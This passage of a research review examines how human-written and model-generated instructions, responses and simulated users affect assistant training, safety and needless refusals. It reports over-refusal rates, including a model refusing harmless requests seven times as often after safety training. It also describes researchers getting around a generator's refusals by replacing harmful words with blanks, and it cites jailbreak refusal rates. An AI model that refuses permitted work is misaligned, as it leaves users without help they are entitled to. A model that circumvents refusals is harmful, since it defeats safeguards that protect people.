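When harmless requests are added to safety examples, a small number of relevant ones can reduce needless refusals more than a very large number of general ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) studies phrases that a student model learns to associate with refusal because they appear in harmful training requests. The researchers extracted these phrases and generated 248 harmless examples containing them. Adding these to the safety data produced far fewer needless refusals than adding about 22,000 examples from Alpaca. Models wrote both sets of requests, so the comparison doesn't test whether human authorship matters.

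*Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that adding harmless requests with dangerous-looking wording reduced both unsafe answers and needless refusals, compared with training on refusals alone. Also adding general harmless requests reduced needless refusals further but made unsafe answers more common. Changing who wrote the responses had a similar effect. When the researchers replaced responses from an existing dataset with ones that the student model, Qwen3-8B, had written itself and that had passed a check, the model refused fewer harmless requests but gave slightly more unsafe answers.

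None of these experiments compared a student trained on human-written safety requests with one trained on model-written requests while keeping the responses the same, so they can't show whether people or models write better ones. They show only that a developer who measures just one of the two errors can easily make the other worse.

### Harms that depend on place and language

Some requests are recognisably harmful only to people who know the local culture or history. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts, a practice known as red-teaming. The speakers wrote 7,419 prompts and labelled each one global if people anywhere would recognise the harm, or local if the harm depends on a culture or its history. One Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. The harm is much clearer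 to a reader who knows that the Badjao are an indigenous group whom the education system has left out.

Local harms made up 34% of the collection, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The writers chose their own topics, so these shares don't measure how common local harms are among real requests.

For each language, the researchers then took 50 global and 50 local human-written prompts as seeds and had Cohere's Command R+ write variations. Two models answered each variation, and GPT-4 chose the better response, which gave 5,457 preference examples. The researchers trained a model on six of the languages, using a mixture of general data and 15% safety examples. GPT-4 judged the model's answers to the human-written prompts. Before training, about 26% of its answers to local prompts and 36% to global ones were harmful.

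| Safety examples used in preference training | Harmful answers to local prompts | Harmful answers to global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

All three versions helped a lot, so the model must have carried over much of what it learned from one kind of harm to the other. Surprisingly, local examples worked best even for global harms, and adding global examples made the results worse. With supervised training alone, the three versions differed by less than two points, so the advantage of local examples may not be reliable.

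GPT-4 also missed a lot of harm. In one sample, native speakers judged 30.5% of the trained model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 judged 14.4% harmful. By either measure, the rate was about half that of the original model. The researchers didn't measure needless refusal directly, but GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to ordinary requests in 71% of comparisons.

A wholly model-written set can miss local harms because of how it is built. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) introduces RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages. Its creators used the same procedure for each language to keep the questions and hazard types consistent, and they acknowledge that the data may lack cultural nuance. They also found that safety training in English didn't transfer reliably to other languages.

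The language itself may be a bigger obstacle than the local content. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that, within a language, models' internal representations of harmful requests were very similar whether the requests were literally translated or culturally adapted. Both were only weakly connected to what the models had learned from English safety data. This evidence is correlational. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in languages with little training data as in those with plenty, even when users had no harmful intent.

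Whether models refuse more or less often in another language can depend on whose perspective they answer from. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models in English and in Arabic, Persian and Turkish. In the local languages, they refused less often when answering as a person from the region and more often when answering as an outside observer. The researchers think mostly English safety data would produce this pattern, but they didn't test that explanation by changing the data.

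Even native speakers don't always agree on what is harmful. For *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) asked people from seven South-East Asian countries to list culturally sensitive topics, 1,338 in all, and write a safe and an unsafe prompt about each. The researchers tested safeguard models, which classify requests or responses as safe or harmful, and general models doing the same job. On average, the models scored 5 to 6 points out of 100 lower when classifying prompts in the local languages than in English.

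They also tested requests for content that promotes things people shouldn't do in a given country. GPT-4o scored 98.1 on the native speakers' own prompts in local languages but 59.7 on these requests. The gap probably overstates their difficulty, because the scoring method gives lower scores when fewer of the prompts are harmful. Many of these requests were in a "sensitive" category, which the researchers created because annotators disagreed about matters such as criticism of Thailand's royal family. The researchers counted this category as safe. A safety label from one native speaker can therefore reflect a personal view as much as a local norm.

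### Finding a failure and multiplying examples of it

A model can write thousands of rare requests once somebody has identified the kind, which is the strongest reply to the complaint that such requests are missing. In *RefusalBench* (2025), models created unanswerable questions by altering answerable examples in set ways so that refusing became the correct response. This produced two tests with about 1,500 examples each. *FalseReject* (2025) generates large numbers of harmless requests that look dangerous, with human annotators checking the test set. For *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a generator turned simple harmless examples into harder borderline ones. Its prompt describes what to look for, such as a good intention combined with a questionable method.

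Neuwinger and colleagues took this furthest, turning 2,500 harmful English prompts from an existing dataset into 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. To get around the generator's refusals, they had it replace the harmful words in each prompt with labelled blanks, which left a template harmless enough to translate. The generator then filled the blanks with harmful terms, harmless terms or names from the local culture, and another model checked the results.

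They trained several models on a mix of refusals, harmless answers and general data, then applied preference training. The table shows the effect on four assistants, measured with translated prompts from a separate collection.

| Student model | Harmful compliance: before | Harmful compliance: after | Needless refusal: before | Needless refusal: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 19.8% |
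| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 6.0% |

Compliance with harmful requests fell in every case, but Olmo became seven times as likely to refuse a harmless request. All four models also lost between 7 and 16 points on a school maths test. Some of the refusals may have been reasonable, because safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed a sample and agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels, compared with 91% of the harmful ones. Swapping a dangerous word for a mild one often left a request that still looked harmful, so convincing harmless examples may be harder to make than harmful ones.

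Using a model to multiply examples has also worked for local harms. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had a model write prompts based on a specified country, topic, language and type of person. The final dataset had 870,000 examples per language. Thirty-two native speakers reviewed samples and rated 79.5% as high quality and 8.2% as low quality. The researchers trained safeguard models on this data and tested them on the earlier benchmark's cultural prompts. Their largest model averaged 80.0 for classifying prompts, compared with about 72 for safeguards of a similar size trained on translated data.

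The SEA-Guard models started from base models already good at South-East Asian languages, which may explain part of that lead. A much larger safeguard from Google, ShieldGemma 27B, came close with 78.0. Even so, a safeguard trained entirely on model-written examples did well on requests written by native speakers, which is good evidence that a model can turn a set of local cases into many more. It is less clear that an assistant would benefit as much, since it has to write a suitable reply as well as recognise the harm.

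Many examples in a large dataset can also share a clue that gives away the label. Synthetic safety data often phrases safe requests as questions and harmful ones as commands, so a model can learn to recognise the grammar instead of the danger. SEA-Guard removed examples whose label a simple word-counting program could confidently predict, which cut the set from a million examples per language to 870,000 with little effect on performance.

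There is much less evidence about discovering new kinds of failure. People chose the 53 topic categories for SEA-Guard, the types of unanswerable question in RefusalBench and the definition of a borderline request. The work was divided similarly for IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark. According to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), native speakers wrote prompts about risks specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and supernatural claims, and edited machine translations for the regional languages.

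Models can do some of the discovery. A model compiled the lists of local groups, events and institutions that Neuwinger and colleagues used to fill their templates. Prompts with local names led to harmful answers about as often as otherwise identical prompts with generic terms, but often for different requests. Of the failures that occurred with only one version, about 45% occurred with the local names. However, the original English prompts had already defined the types of harm, and the model could suggest only names it had learned.

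These projects show that a small amount of real data can reveal large gaps. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* recommends collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launching a system like the faculty's chatbot. A sample that size would almost certainly have revealed the demand for timetables. It probably wouldn't include a message from a student thinking about suicide, so developers have to look for requests like that deliberately. The projects don't show that people are better than models at finding new kinds of failure, because none of them gave both the same amount of time to look.

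## Does training on human-written instructions produce a better model?

If generated requests leave out much of what people ask, a model trained on them should be worse than one trained on human-written requests. Researchers have tested this several times. In the best-known early comparison, the model trained on generated requests did better, but that comparison, like most of the others, changed several things at once.

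### What a fair test needs

Suppose a developer trains one student on chat logs and another on Magpie, and the Magpie student scores higher. The two sets of instructions had different authors, but so did the responses. To isolate the effect of the instructions, a researcher has to keep four other things the same:

- the responder, meaning whoever or whatever writes the responses
- the student model and its training settings
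- the number of pairs, and the number of turns in each conversation
- the filtering

It is harder to decide whether to match topics. If chat logs contain more programming requests than generated data does, a researcher could match the topics to measure only the effect of people's phrasing, or leave them unmatched on the grounds that what people choose to ask about is part of what makes their requests useful. None of the chat experiments below matches topics, so their results combine the effects of topic and phrasing.

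### Magpie's lead over WildChat

The case for model-written instructions comes mainly from Magpie. Xu and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3-8B on their own data and on other public datasets, then compared the resulting models on two chat benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and a GPT model judges whether the trained model's response is better than one from GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the share of wins, adjusted so that longer responses gain less of an advantage. Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult user requests and compares the responses with those of an older GPT-4.

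Magpie-Pro's instructions and responses both came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct, and Magpie-Air's from the 8-billion-parameter version.

| Training data | Instructions | Responses | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | Model | Llama-3-70B | 300,000 | 25.08% | 18.9% |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | Model | Llama-3-8B | 300,000 | 22.66% | 14.9% |
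| Magpie-Air, new responses | Model | Qwen2-7B | 300,000 | 15.01% | 13.7% |
| WildChat | People | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 652,000 | 14.62% | 8.7% |
| ShareGPT | People | ChatGPT | 112,000 | 9.73% | 6.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | Model | ChatGPT | 143,000 | 8.52% | 5.1% |
| Self-Instruct, rerun | Model | Llama-3-8B | 100,000 | 7.21% | 4.0% |

A model trained on Magpie-Pro scored more than 10 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than one trained on WildChat, with less than half as many training conversations. AlpacaEval 2 takes its instructions from real user interactions, which if anything should have favoured WildChat.

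WildChat's responses came from older GPT models, while Magpie's came from Llama-3, which complicates the comparison. An experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how much this matters. They kept Magpie-Air's instructions but had Qwen2-7B, which they describe as comparable to or slightly weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, write new responses. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 22.66% to 15.01%, almost exactly WildChat's score. They call this a slight drop and conclude that Magpie's success depends little on which model writes the responses. That conclusion is hard to defend on AlpacaEval 2, where changing the model removed nearly all of Magpie-Air's lead over WildChat. It holds up better on Arena-Hard, where the change removed only about a fifth of the lead.

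The other rows count against the idea that model-written instructions are better. Apart from Magpie, WildChat did best of the instruction-tuning datasets tested, ahead of several with model-written instructions. The Self-Instruct data, which came from the same Llama-3-8B model as Magpie-Air, did worst. When Xu and colleagues cut Magpie-Air to 100,000 conversations to match the size of the Self-Instruct data, Magpie-Air still scored 20.17%. So the way a model generates instructions seems to matter a great deal, though Self-Instruct also prompts for responses differently, which may explain some of the gap.

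Magpie's advantage was also limited to chat. On seven knowledge and reasoning tests, the WildChat student averaged 62.34 and the Magpie-Pro student averaged 61.58.

### The same requests with different responders

Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, measured the effect of the responder more thoroughly. They collected responses to WildChat's prompts from more than 50 openly available models, then trained separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each on 250,000 conversations from a single responder.

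| Responder | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | MMLU-Pro (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.00% | 6.86 | 0.30 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini (52B) | 25.14% | 6.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.91% | 6.23 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.12% | 6.26 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2-7B | 17.26% | 6.03 | 0.30 |
| Command R+ (104B) | 13.44% | 6.05 | 0.32 |

The instructions came from the same people throughout, yet the AlpacaEval 2 scores differed by more than 27 points. The largest responder produced the worst student on that test. MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, hardly moved. (These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues, who used a different student and judge.)

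A responder's benchmark scores, like its size, are a poor guide to how good a student it will produce. Feuer and Hegde checked whether a responder that beats another on a benchmark also produces the better student on that benchmark. Across six benchmarks, it did so half the time, which is no better than chance. Mixing several responders didn't help either, as the student's results were roughly the average of what each would have produced alone.

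They also combined WildChat prompts answered by Qwen2.5-72B with about 120,000 knowledge and algebra examples. A student trained on this mixture beat a Magpie-trained one on average across nine benchmarks. This reverses the result that Magpie is best known for, but the comparison is also unfair because the mixture included the extra examples and a stronger model wrote the responses.

### Real users' instructions with new responses

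The English half of the work by Ma and colleagues comes closest to a fair test. They took the first message from each conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M, removed toxic conversations and duplicates, and had Llama-3.1-405B or Gemma-2-27B write new responses.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 4.15 on MT-Bench after training on the best of the original 2023 responses to these instructions, and 6.82 after training on Llama-3.1-405B's responses to the same instructions. Researchers who had used the logs unchanged would have concluded that human-written instructions make very poor training data.

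They then compared their dataset with three versions of Magpie, using the same number of pairs each time and Llama-3.1-8B as the student:

| Pairs | Responder for human instructions | Responder for Magpie | Human instructions | Magpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | Llama-3.1-405B | Llama-3.1-405B | 6.20 | 5.61 |
| 200,000 | Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-27B | 6.50 | 5.82 |
| 300,000 | Llama-3.1-405B | Llama-3.1-70B | 6.54 | 6.40 |

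Models trained on human-written instructions scored higher in all three comparisons. In the two most informative comparisons, the same model wrote the responses for both sets, and the leads were 0.59 and 0.68 points. The comparison with 300,000 pairs is harder to interpret because a larger model wrote the responses for the human set, yet the lead was much smaller. The Magpie set also included multi-turn conversations, while the human set had only single exchanges.

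That last difference probably explains the one student that did better with Magpie. For the other students, Ma and colleagues compared their full set of about 453,000 pairs with only the 300,000-pair Magpie set.

| Student | Overall: human | Overall: Magpie | First turn: human | First turn: Magpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.10 | 5.61 | 7.67 | 6.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.82 | 6.40 | 7.54 | 6.86 |
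| Gemma-2-9B | 6.79 | 6.47 | 7.39 | 7.23 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 6.49 | 6.85 | 7.50 | 7.16 |

OLMo-2 scored higher on the opening question when trained on human-written instructions than when trained on Magpie, but lower on the follow-up (5.39 against 6.50). The lower score seems to come from a lack of training on longer conversations, which has nothing to do with who wrote the instructions.

These results are limited because MT-Bench has only 80 questions and GPT-4 was the only judge. Scoring five points higher on ten questions would alone produce a gap of about 0.6 in the average score. Ma and colleagues sampled five responses to each question, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't show whether the results would hold with other questions or another training run.

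Another weakness is how the human set was reduced. A model scored every response, and only the highest-scoring pairs were kept. The smallest comparison used the top 11% of the human set. It isn't clear that this selection helped much. With Gemma-2-27B's responses, the top 200,000 pairs scored 6.50 and the full set 6.40, but with Llama-3.1-405B's, the full set scored higher than either selection. A random sample of the same size would have shown how much the selection mattered.

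Human-written instructions also carry a risk of leakage, where test questions end up in the training data. Feuer and Hegde chose WildChat over LMSYS-Chat-1M partly because WildChat had relatively few questions from common tests. Visitors to the LMSYS site came to compare models, and some may well have pasted in benchmark questions. The cleaning Ma and colleagues describe would not have removed these.

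Even so, this is the best evidence that real users' instructions are worth having. The result held with two different responders, and both leads were large for a test on which the strongest responder itself scored only 8.33.

### Some of Magpie's instructions may be recycled

Comparisons with Magpie also assume that its instructions are new. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested this on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They gave the 13-billion-parameter version only the marker that opens a user's turn, as Magpie does, and collected a million outputs. They then searched the model's 939,000 instruction-tuning examples for the closest match in meaning to each output.

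Many outputs were near-copies of training examples. One was an arithmetic question that differed from a training example only in its incorrect answer options. The pair scored 0.70 on a standard measure of matching characters, below the usual cutoff of 0.9 for memorised text, but 0.99 on embedding similarity. Barbero and colleagues estimate that character matching would miss at least nine-tenths of the examples that can be extracted this way.

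This explains why Magpie works, a question Xu and colleagues left open. It also makes model-generated and human-written instructions harder to separate. If Llama-3 behaves like OLMo 2, some of Magpie's instructions are close copies of examples Meta collected, and people may have written some of those examples. Nobody outside Meta can check how many. Human writing may therefore account for some of Magpie's good results, and the comparison by Ma and colleagues may understate the difference between human-written instructions and truly model-written ones.

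### More variety doesn't close the gap

Generated data may fall short because it lacks variety, in which case a more varied set would do as well as human-written data. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, tested this on two tasks, answering questions about long stories and completing five-sentence stories. For each task, they generated seven versions of a dataset, each more varied than the last. They controlled the variety of the questions by replacing some with paraphrases of others, and the variety of the story completions by changing the number of topics the generator could draw on. They trained three student models, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured their loss on held-out human examples.

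More variety generally improved the students, but those trained on real data did better at every level of variety. In the story-completion task, some generated sets were more varied than the real one and still produced worse students. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, a systematic difference between generated and real examples. Adding topics raised their measure of this shift from 2.45 for the least varied set of stories to 3.02 for the most varied.

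The experiment is a useful warning about diversity scores, but it provides little evidence about assistants. The loss measures how well a student predicts text from the same collection as its real training data, which gives real data an advantage. The generator's prompt also imposed rules, such as a limit of 15 words per sentence, which may have caused part of the shift. The human and generated sets differed in both questions and answers, so the result can't be attributed to the questions or the answers alone.

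### Why students often learn more from models' responses

For responses, the evidence points in the opposite direction. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) kept the questions from existing datasets and compared the human-written solutions with ones by GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used about 1,000 training examples per task, and fewer for programming. The table shows the accuracy of one student, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

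| Task | Human solutions | GPT-4 solutions | Claude solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 43.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| Algebra | 20.6% | 30.2% | 27.7% |
| Common-sense questions | 68.0% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| Short Python programs | 27.6% | 35.4% | 37.0% |

Mistral scored 41.3% on school maths before any of this training, and training on 1,000 human solutions barely changed that score. Human solutions also damaged other skills. Training on human algebra solutions lowered Mistral's school maths score to 26.4%, whereas training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems raised it to 55.3%. The other student model, Llama-2-13B-chat, gained less from model-written solutions and barely improved on Python programs.

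The usual explanation is that models spell out more of their reasoning. Ren and colleagues argue that familiarity matters too. They measure it with perplexity, which shows how surprising a response $y$ is to the student before training:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the instruction-tuning loss for a single pair. For example, a loss of 1.04 gives a perplexity of about 2.8, which is equivalent to choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens at each step. Responses from all four tested models had lower perplexity than human-written responses, even when the responding model and the student came from different families.

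To separate the effect of familiarity from that of detail, they had GPT-4 expand the human solutions step by step while keeping the human style. On school maths, training on these expanded solutions, which averaged 315 tokens, gave 50.6% accuracy. Training on GPT-4's own solutions, which averaged 180 tokens, gave 59.7%. Extra detail seems to account for only some of the 16-point advantage that GPT-4's solutions had over the original human ones.

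Familiarity is a plausible explanation for the rest, though perplexity is an imperfect measure of it. Text that spells out every step is also easier to predict, so detail and familiarity are hard to separate. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that base models learned most from text that they or closely related models had generated, but that the average likelihood they assigned to a text didn't explain which text helped. Those models trained on text generated without a prompt, so the finding may not apply to instruction tuning. Still, a developer probably can't choose a responder by perplexity alone. Model family isn't a reliable guide either, since Qwen2.5-72B was a far better responder for a Llama student than Llama-3.3-70B was.

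These results have limits. Both of Ren and colleagues' student models were already assistants, so they had probably learned to write like assistants. The tasks also have right answers, and the human solutions were often terse. A solution that says "form a right triangle" and jumps to the answer is a poor lesson for a small model, but that doesn't mean people write worse advice than models do about a difficult conversation with a parent.

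Unfamiliar wording should do less harm in an instruction than in a response, because the student model only has to respond to a user's fragments and typing errors, not imitate them. This helps explain why Ma and colleagues could do well with human instructions while replacing every response.

### How much does instruction tuning teach?

If instruction tuning mostly brings out what a model already knows, the source of the instructions should matter less. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest version of this argument. It compares ordinary training, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, with LoRA, which needs less compute and trains a small set of extra parameters while leaving the originals unchanged. The comparison used both human-written datasets, such as Dolly, and model-written ones, such as Alpaca.

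After LoRA training, the student mostly chose the same tokens it would have chosen before. The changes were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence, which suggests that it had learned how to begin a sentence and that the rest came from its earlier training. Increasing the data from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000 did not significantly change GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth or engagement.

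Full fine-tuning changed the student's word choices throughout the response, often for the worse. A student trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples answered more factually than one fully fine-tuned on 326,000. When the fully fine-tuned student made things up, it often borrowed words from training examples on similar subjects.

Some of the other results also fit the idea that the students were mainly learning a manner of answering. Changing the responder greatly altered AlpacaEval 2 scores but hardly affected knowledge scores. Xu and colleagues gained only one point on AlpacaEval 2 by increasing Magpie-Air's unfiltered data from 300,000 conversations to three million.

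But this doesn't mean that any thousand instructions would do. Ghosh and colleagues showed that LoRA gained little from more examples of the same kind, not that the kind doesn't matter. Ma and colleagues adjusted all the parameters and found a clear difference between human instructions and Magpie's at the same dataset size. Manner also covers much of what users care about, including whether a response asks a clarifying question or refuses. Those decisions are made in the first few words, where LoRA had the most effect.

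### What the same money buys

Most of these experiments compare equal numbers of examples, but developers are limited by their budgets. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model-made preference data at equal cost. It estimated that a human example costs $1.30, while a model-made example costs about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summarisation. For helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human examples or about 98,000 model-made ones. The researchers trained three student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first on the preferred responses and then with direct preference optimisation. A judge model compared the students' responses with reference responses from existing human datasets.

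At every budget up to $1,000, model-made data matched or beat every human source. For helpfulness, the best human source, HelpSteer3, overtook the best model-made result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three students. On summarisation, human data never caught up. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best win rates were 59% with human data and 72% with model-made data. Small amounts of human data even made summarisation worse. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of comparisons before training and 20% after training on 230 human examples, and it needed about 6,000 to recover.

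For a developer paying annotators, that is a strong argument for starting with model-made data. The comparison looks different per example, because the $13,000 budget bought 10,000 human examples and $100 bought about as many model-made ones. On helpfulness, two students did better with 10,000 human examples than with any model-made set of roughly 10,000 to 98,000 examples. Adding model-made data also stopped helping early, and Olmo-3-7B's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 level, as more of its responses broke off mid-sentence.

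The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the instructions, because the responses and preference labels changed too. The human sources also differed from one another. In HelpSteer3, annotators with explicit guidelines compared responses from AI assistants, whereas in SHP, Reddit users wrote the responses and their votes determined which was better. Students trained on SHP performed worse than before training. This fits the finding that human-written responses can be poor training material for an assistant, although noisy votes may have contributed just as much.

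The result has two other limitations. The generator was a small, 8-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might raise the maximum performance achievable with model-made data. Also, $1.30 is the estimated cost of paying annotators, but a developer with a popular product can collect real instructions at little extra cost and have a model write the responses.

### What these benchmarks can't detect

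A better score on AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench doesn't show that a student handles the requests that generators tend to leave out any better. Safety is the plainest example. Xu and colleagues' Magpie-Pro student beat Meta's official assistant on AlpacaEval 2, by 25.08% to 22.92%, but it refused only 80% of jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safety training), while Meta's refused 93%. They didn't report this test for the WildChat student. Ma and colleagues removed conversations flagged as toxic before training, so their comparison can't show whether real users' dangerous requests would have helped.

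Rare requests hardly affect a benchmark's average score. If one in 200 requests is of a given type, a representative set the size of AlpacaEval 2 would contain about four examples, and MT-Bench would probably contain none. Benchmarks can easily miss cultural knowledge too. The benefit of native Thai data barely showed up even on translated Thai tests, and it would presumably show up even less on an English benchmark.

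When an instruction is ambiguous, the benchmarks may reward the wrong behaviour. AlpacaEval 2 judges a single response, so a student that asks a sensible question competes with one that guesses confidently and gives a full answer. The judge has no more information about what the user meant than the student does, so it can't detect a wrong guess. Measuring how well a student asks questions requires a user who can reply, and MT-Bench's second turn doesn't provide one because its follow-up questions are written in advance. If the student asks which customers count as "top", the next message won't answer.

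## Does training with simulated users help real users?

Some developers train assistants with user simulators because a simulator can answer clarifying questions. This helps only if the simulator behaves enough like the assistant's real users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this by training copies of one assistant with different simulated users and then having people talk to the trained copies. Their study is closer to a fair test than most of the dataset comparisons because the assistant writes all its own responses, the same judges score them, and only the source of the user's messages changes.

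### How the training works

The main student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model that Alibaba had already trained as an assistant. Before training began, another model summarised what the user wanted in each of several hundred thousand WildChat conversations. The procedure then repeats a loop:

1. Give the simulator one of these goals, and hide it from the assistant.
2. Let the two converse until the simulator ends the conversation or they reach five exchanges, a limit that covers 91% of WildChat conversations.
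3. Have two judge models, which can see the goal, score the conversation from 0 to 10 for how well the assistant served it. The average of the two scores is the reward.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make the responses from better conversations more probable.

For the last step, the assistant holds five conversations from each starting point, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

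Here $r_i$ is the reward for conversation $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five rewards. If the rewards are 8, 6, 6, 5 and 5, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.1. The first conversation gets +1.8, so its responses become more probable, and the last two get −0.9 each. A full run takes about 100,000 simulated conversations. The simulator stays the same throughout.

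Because the assistant can't see the goal, it can gain by finding out what the user wants. How much it gains depends on how much the simulated user leaves unsaid. The researchers built four simulators from the same model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

- The fully role-played simulator follows a prompt to act as a user who makes little effort, starts vaguely and sometimes makes mistakes. It writes every message. Most earlier work used simulators of this kind.
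- The second simulator opens with a message that a WildChat user really typed, and role-plays the rest.
- The third also starts from a real message, but its prompt varies from one conversation to the next. It might play an impatient user, for example, or a careless typist.
- The fine-tuned simulator learned to write users' messages from about 269,000 English WildChat conversations, by the same method as UserLM. It starts from a real first message too.

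### What people preferred

The researchers recruited 283 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each person chose a topic for a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement, and answered a few questions about it, such as who would read it. They then wrote to two unnamed assistants at once for at least five turns. After every message, they picked the better response, explained their choice and continued from that response.

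| Comparison | Share won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5% to 54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3% to 61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator, against trained with role-played | 57.3% | 53.4% to 61.1% |

(A tie counts as half a win.)

These participants detected no benefit from training with the fully role-played simulator, even though the assistant's average score in conversations with that simulator had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The other assistant had a real but modest advantage over the untrained model, which still won about 42% of the comparisons.

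Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as personal and natural, though some found its responses too long or too literary when they wanted something short. They liked the other trained assistant for its complete, tidy drafts but often called it stiff and heavy on bullet points.

The study covered only writing tasks, partly because open-ended chats would have led people to share personal information. Writing tasks favour the fine-tuned simulator, because writing help is the most common kind of request in WildChat. Its advantage might be smaller on a product that people mostly use to look up facts.

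The format also compares the assistants' individual responses more than how well each would handle a whole conversation alone. Both assistants continued from whichever response the participant had just chosen, so each often built on the other's work.

### Openings and later messages

People compared only the assistants trained with two of the four simulators, and those two simulators differ in both the first message and the later ones. To separate the effects of the first message from those of later messages, the researchers used WildBench, a benchmark made from 1,024 WildChat conversations kept out of training. The assistant reads a conversation so far and writes the next response. Three other judge models check the response against a list of about 11 requirements specific to that conversation.

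| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Fully role-played | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-played after a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| The same, with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The fine-tuned simulator beats the fully role-played one by 7.9 points. Starting with a real message accounts for 3.0 of these points, and the fine-tuned model's later messages account for the other 4.9. Personas closed only 1.1 of those 4.9 points. So a developer with some logs could get more than a third of the benefit on this benchmark without training a simulator.

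The simulators ranked in the same order when the researchers repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant. This repetition is useful because they trained each assistant only once per simulator. The intervals they report reflect variation between participants or test questions, but not between training runs.

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the fully role-played simulator by the most in creative writing (12.9 points), role play (11.8) and editing (10.2). The difference was not statistically significant in either mathematics or coding. The researchers suggest success on those tasks depends mostly on whether the model can solve the problem. This fits the instruction-tuning results, where changing the data affected chat scores a lot and knowledge scores very little.

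They also grouped some of the requirements by what they test. "Neutrality & Cultural Sensitivity" was among the groups with the largest gains over the untrained assistant, but this is weak evidence that the training addresses the complaint about missing cultural detail. The two sample requirements in this group are that a response stays polite to a confused user and that it gives a balanced view of a company's workplace culture. Neither involves the facts or norms of a particular place, and all the training and test conversations were in English.

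Another weakness of WildBench as evidence is that it comes from WildChat, the same logs that trained the fine-tuned simulator. The study with participants was the paper's only test on users from outside WildChat.

### Practising with the wrong partner

Suh and colleagues attribute the results to a mismatch between training and use. The situations an assistant has to handle depend on what the user says. With a role-played user, the assistant mostly practises situations that follow from clear, cooperative replies. Real users are less orderly and lead the assistant into situations it has practised little.

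If this is right, an assistant trained with a role-played user should do well with that user and worse with a more realistic one. The researchers tested this by pairing every assistant with every simulator. They also added a second fine-tuned simulator that no assistant had trained with. They trained it on a later release of WildChat, after removing the conversations that were also in the first release. Scores range from 0 to 100.

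| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with fully role-played | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-played with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
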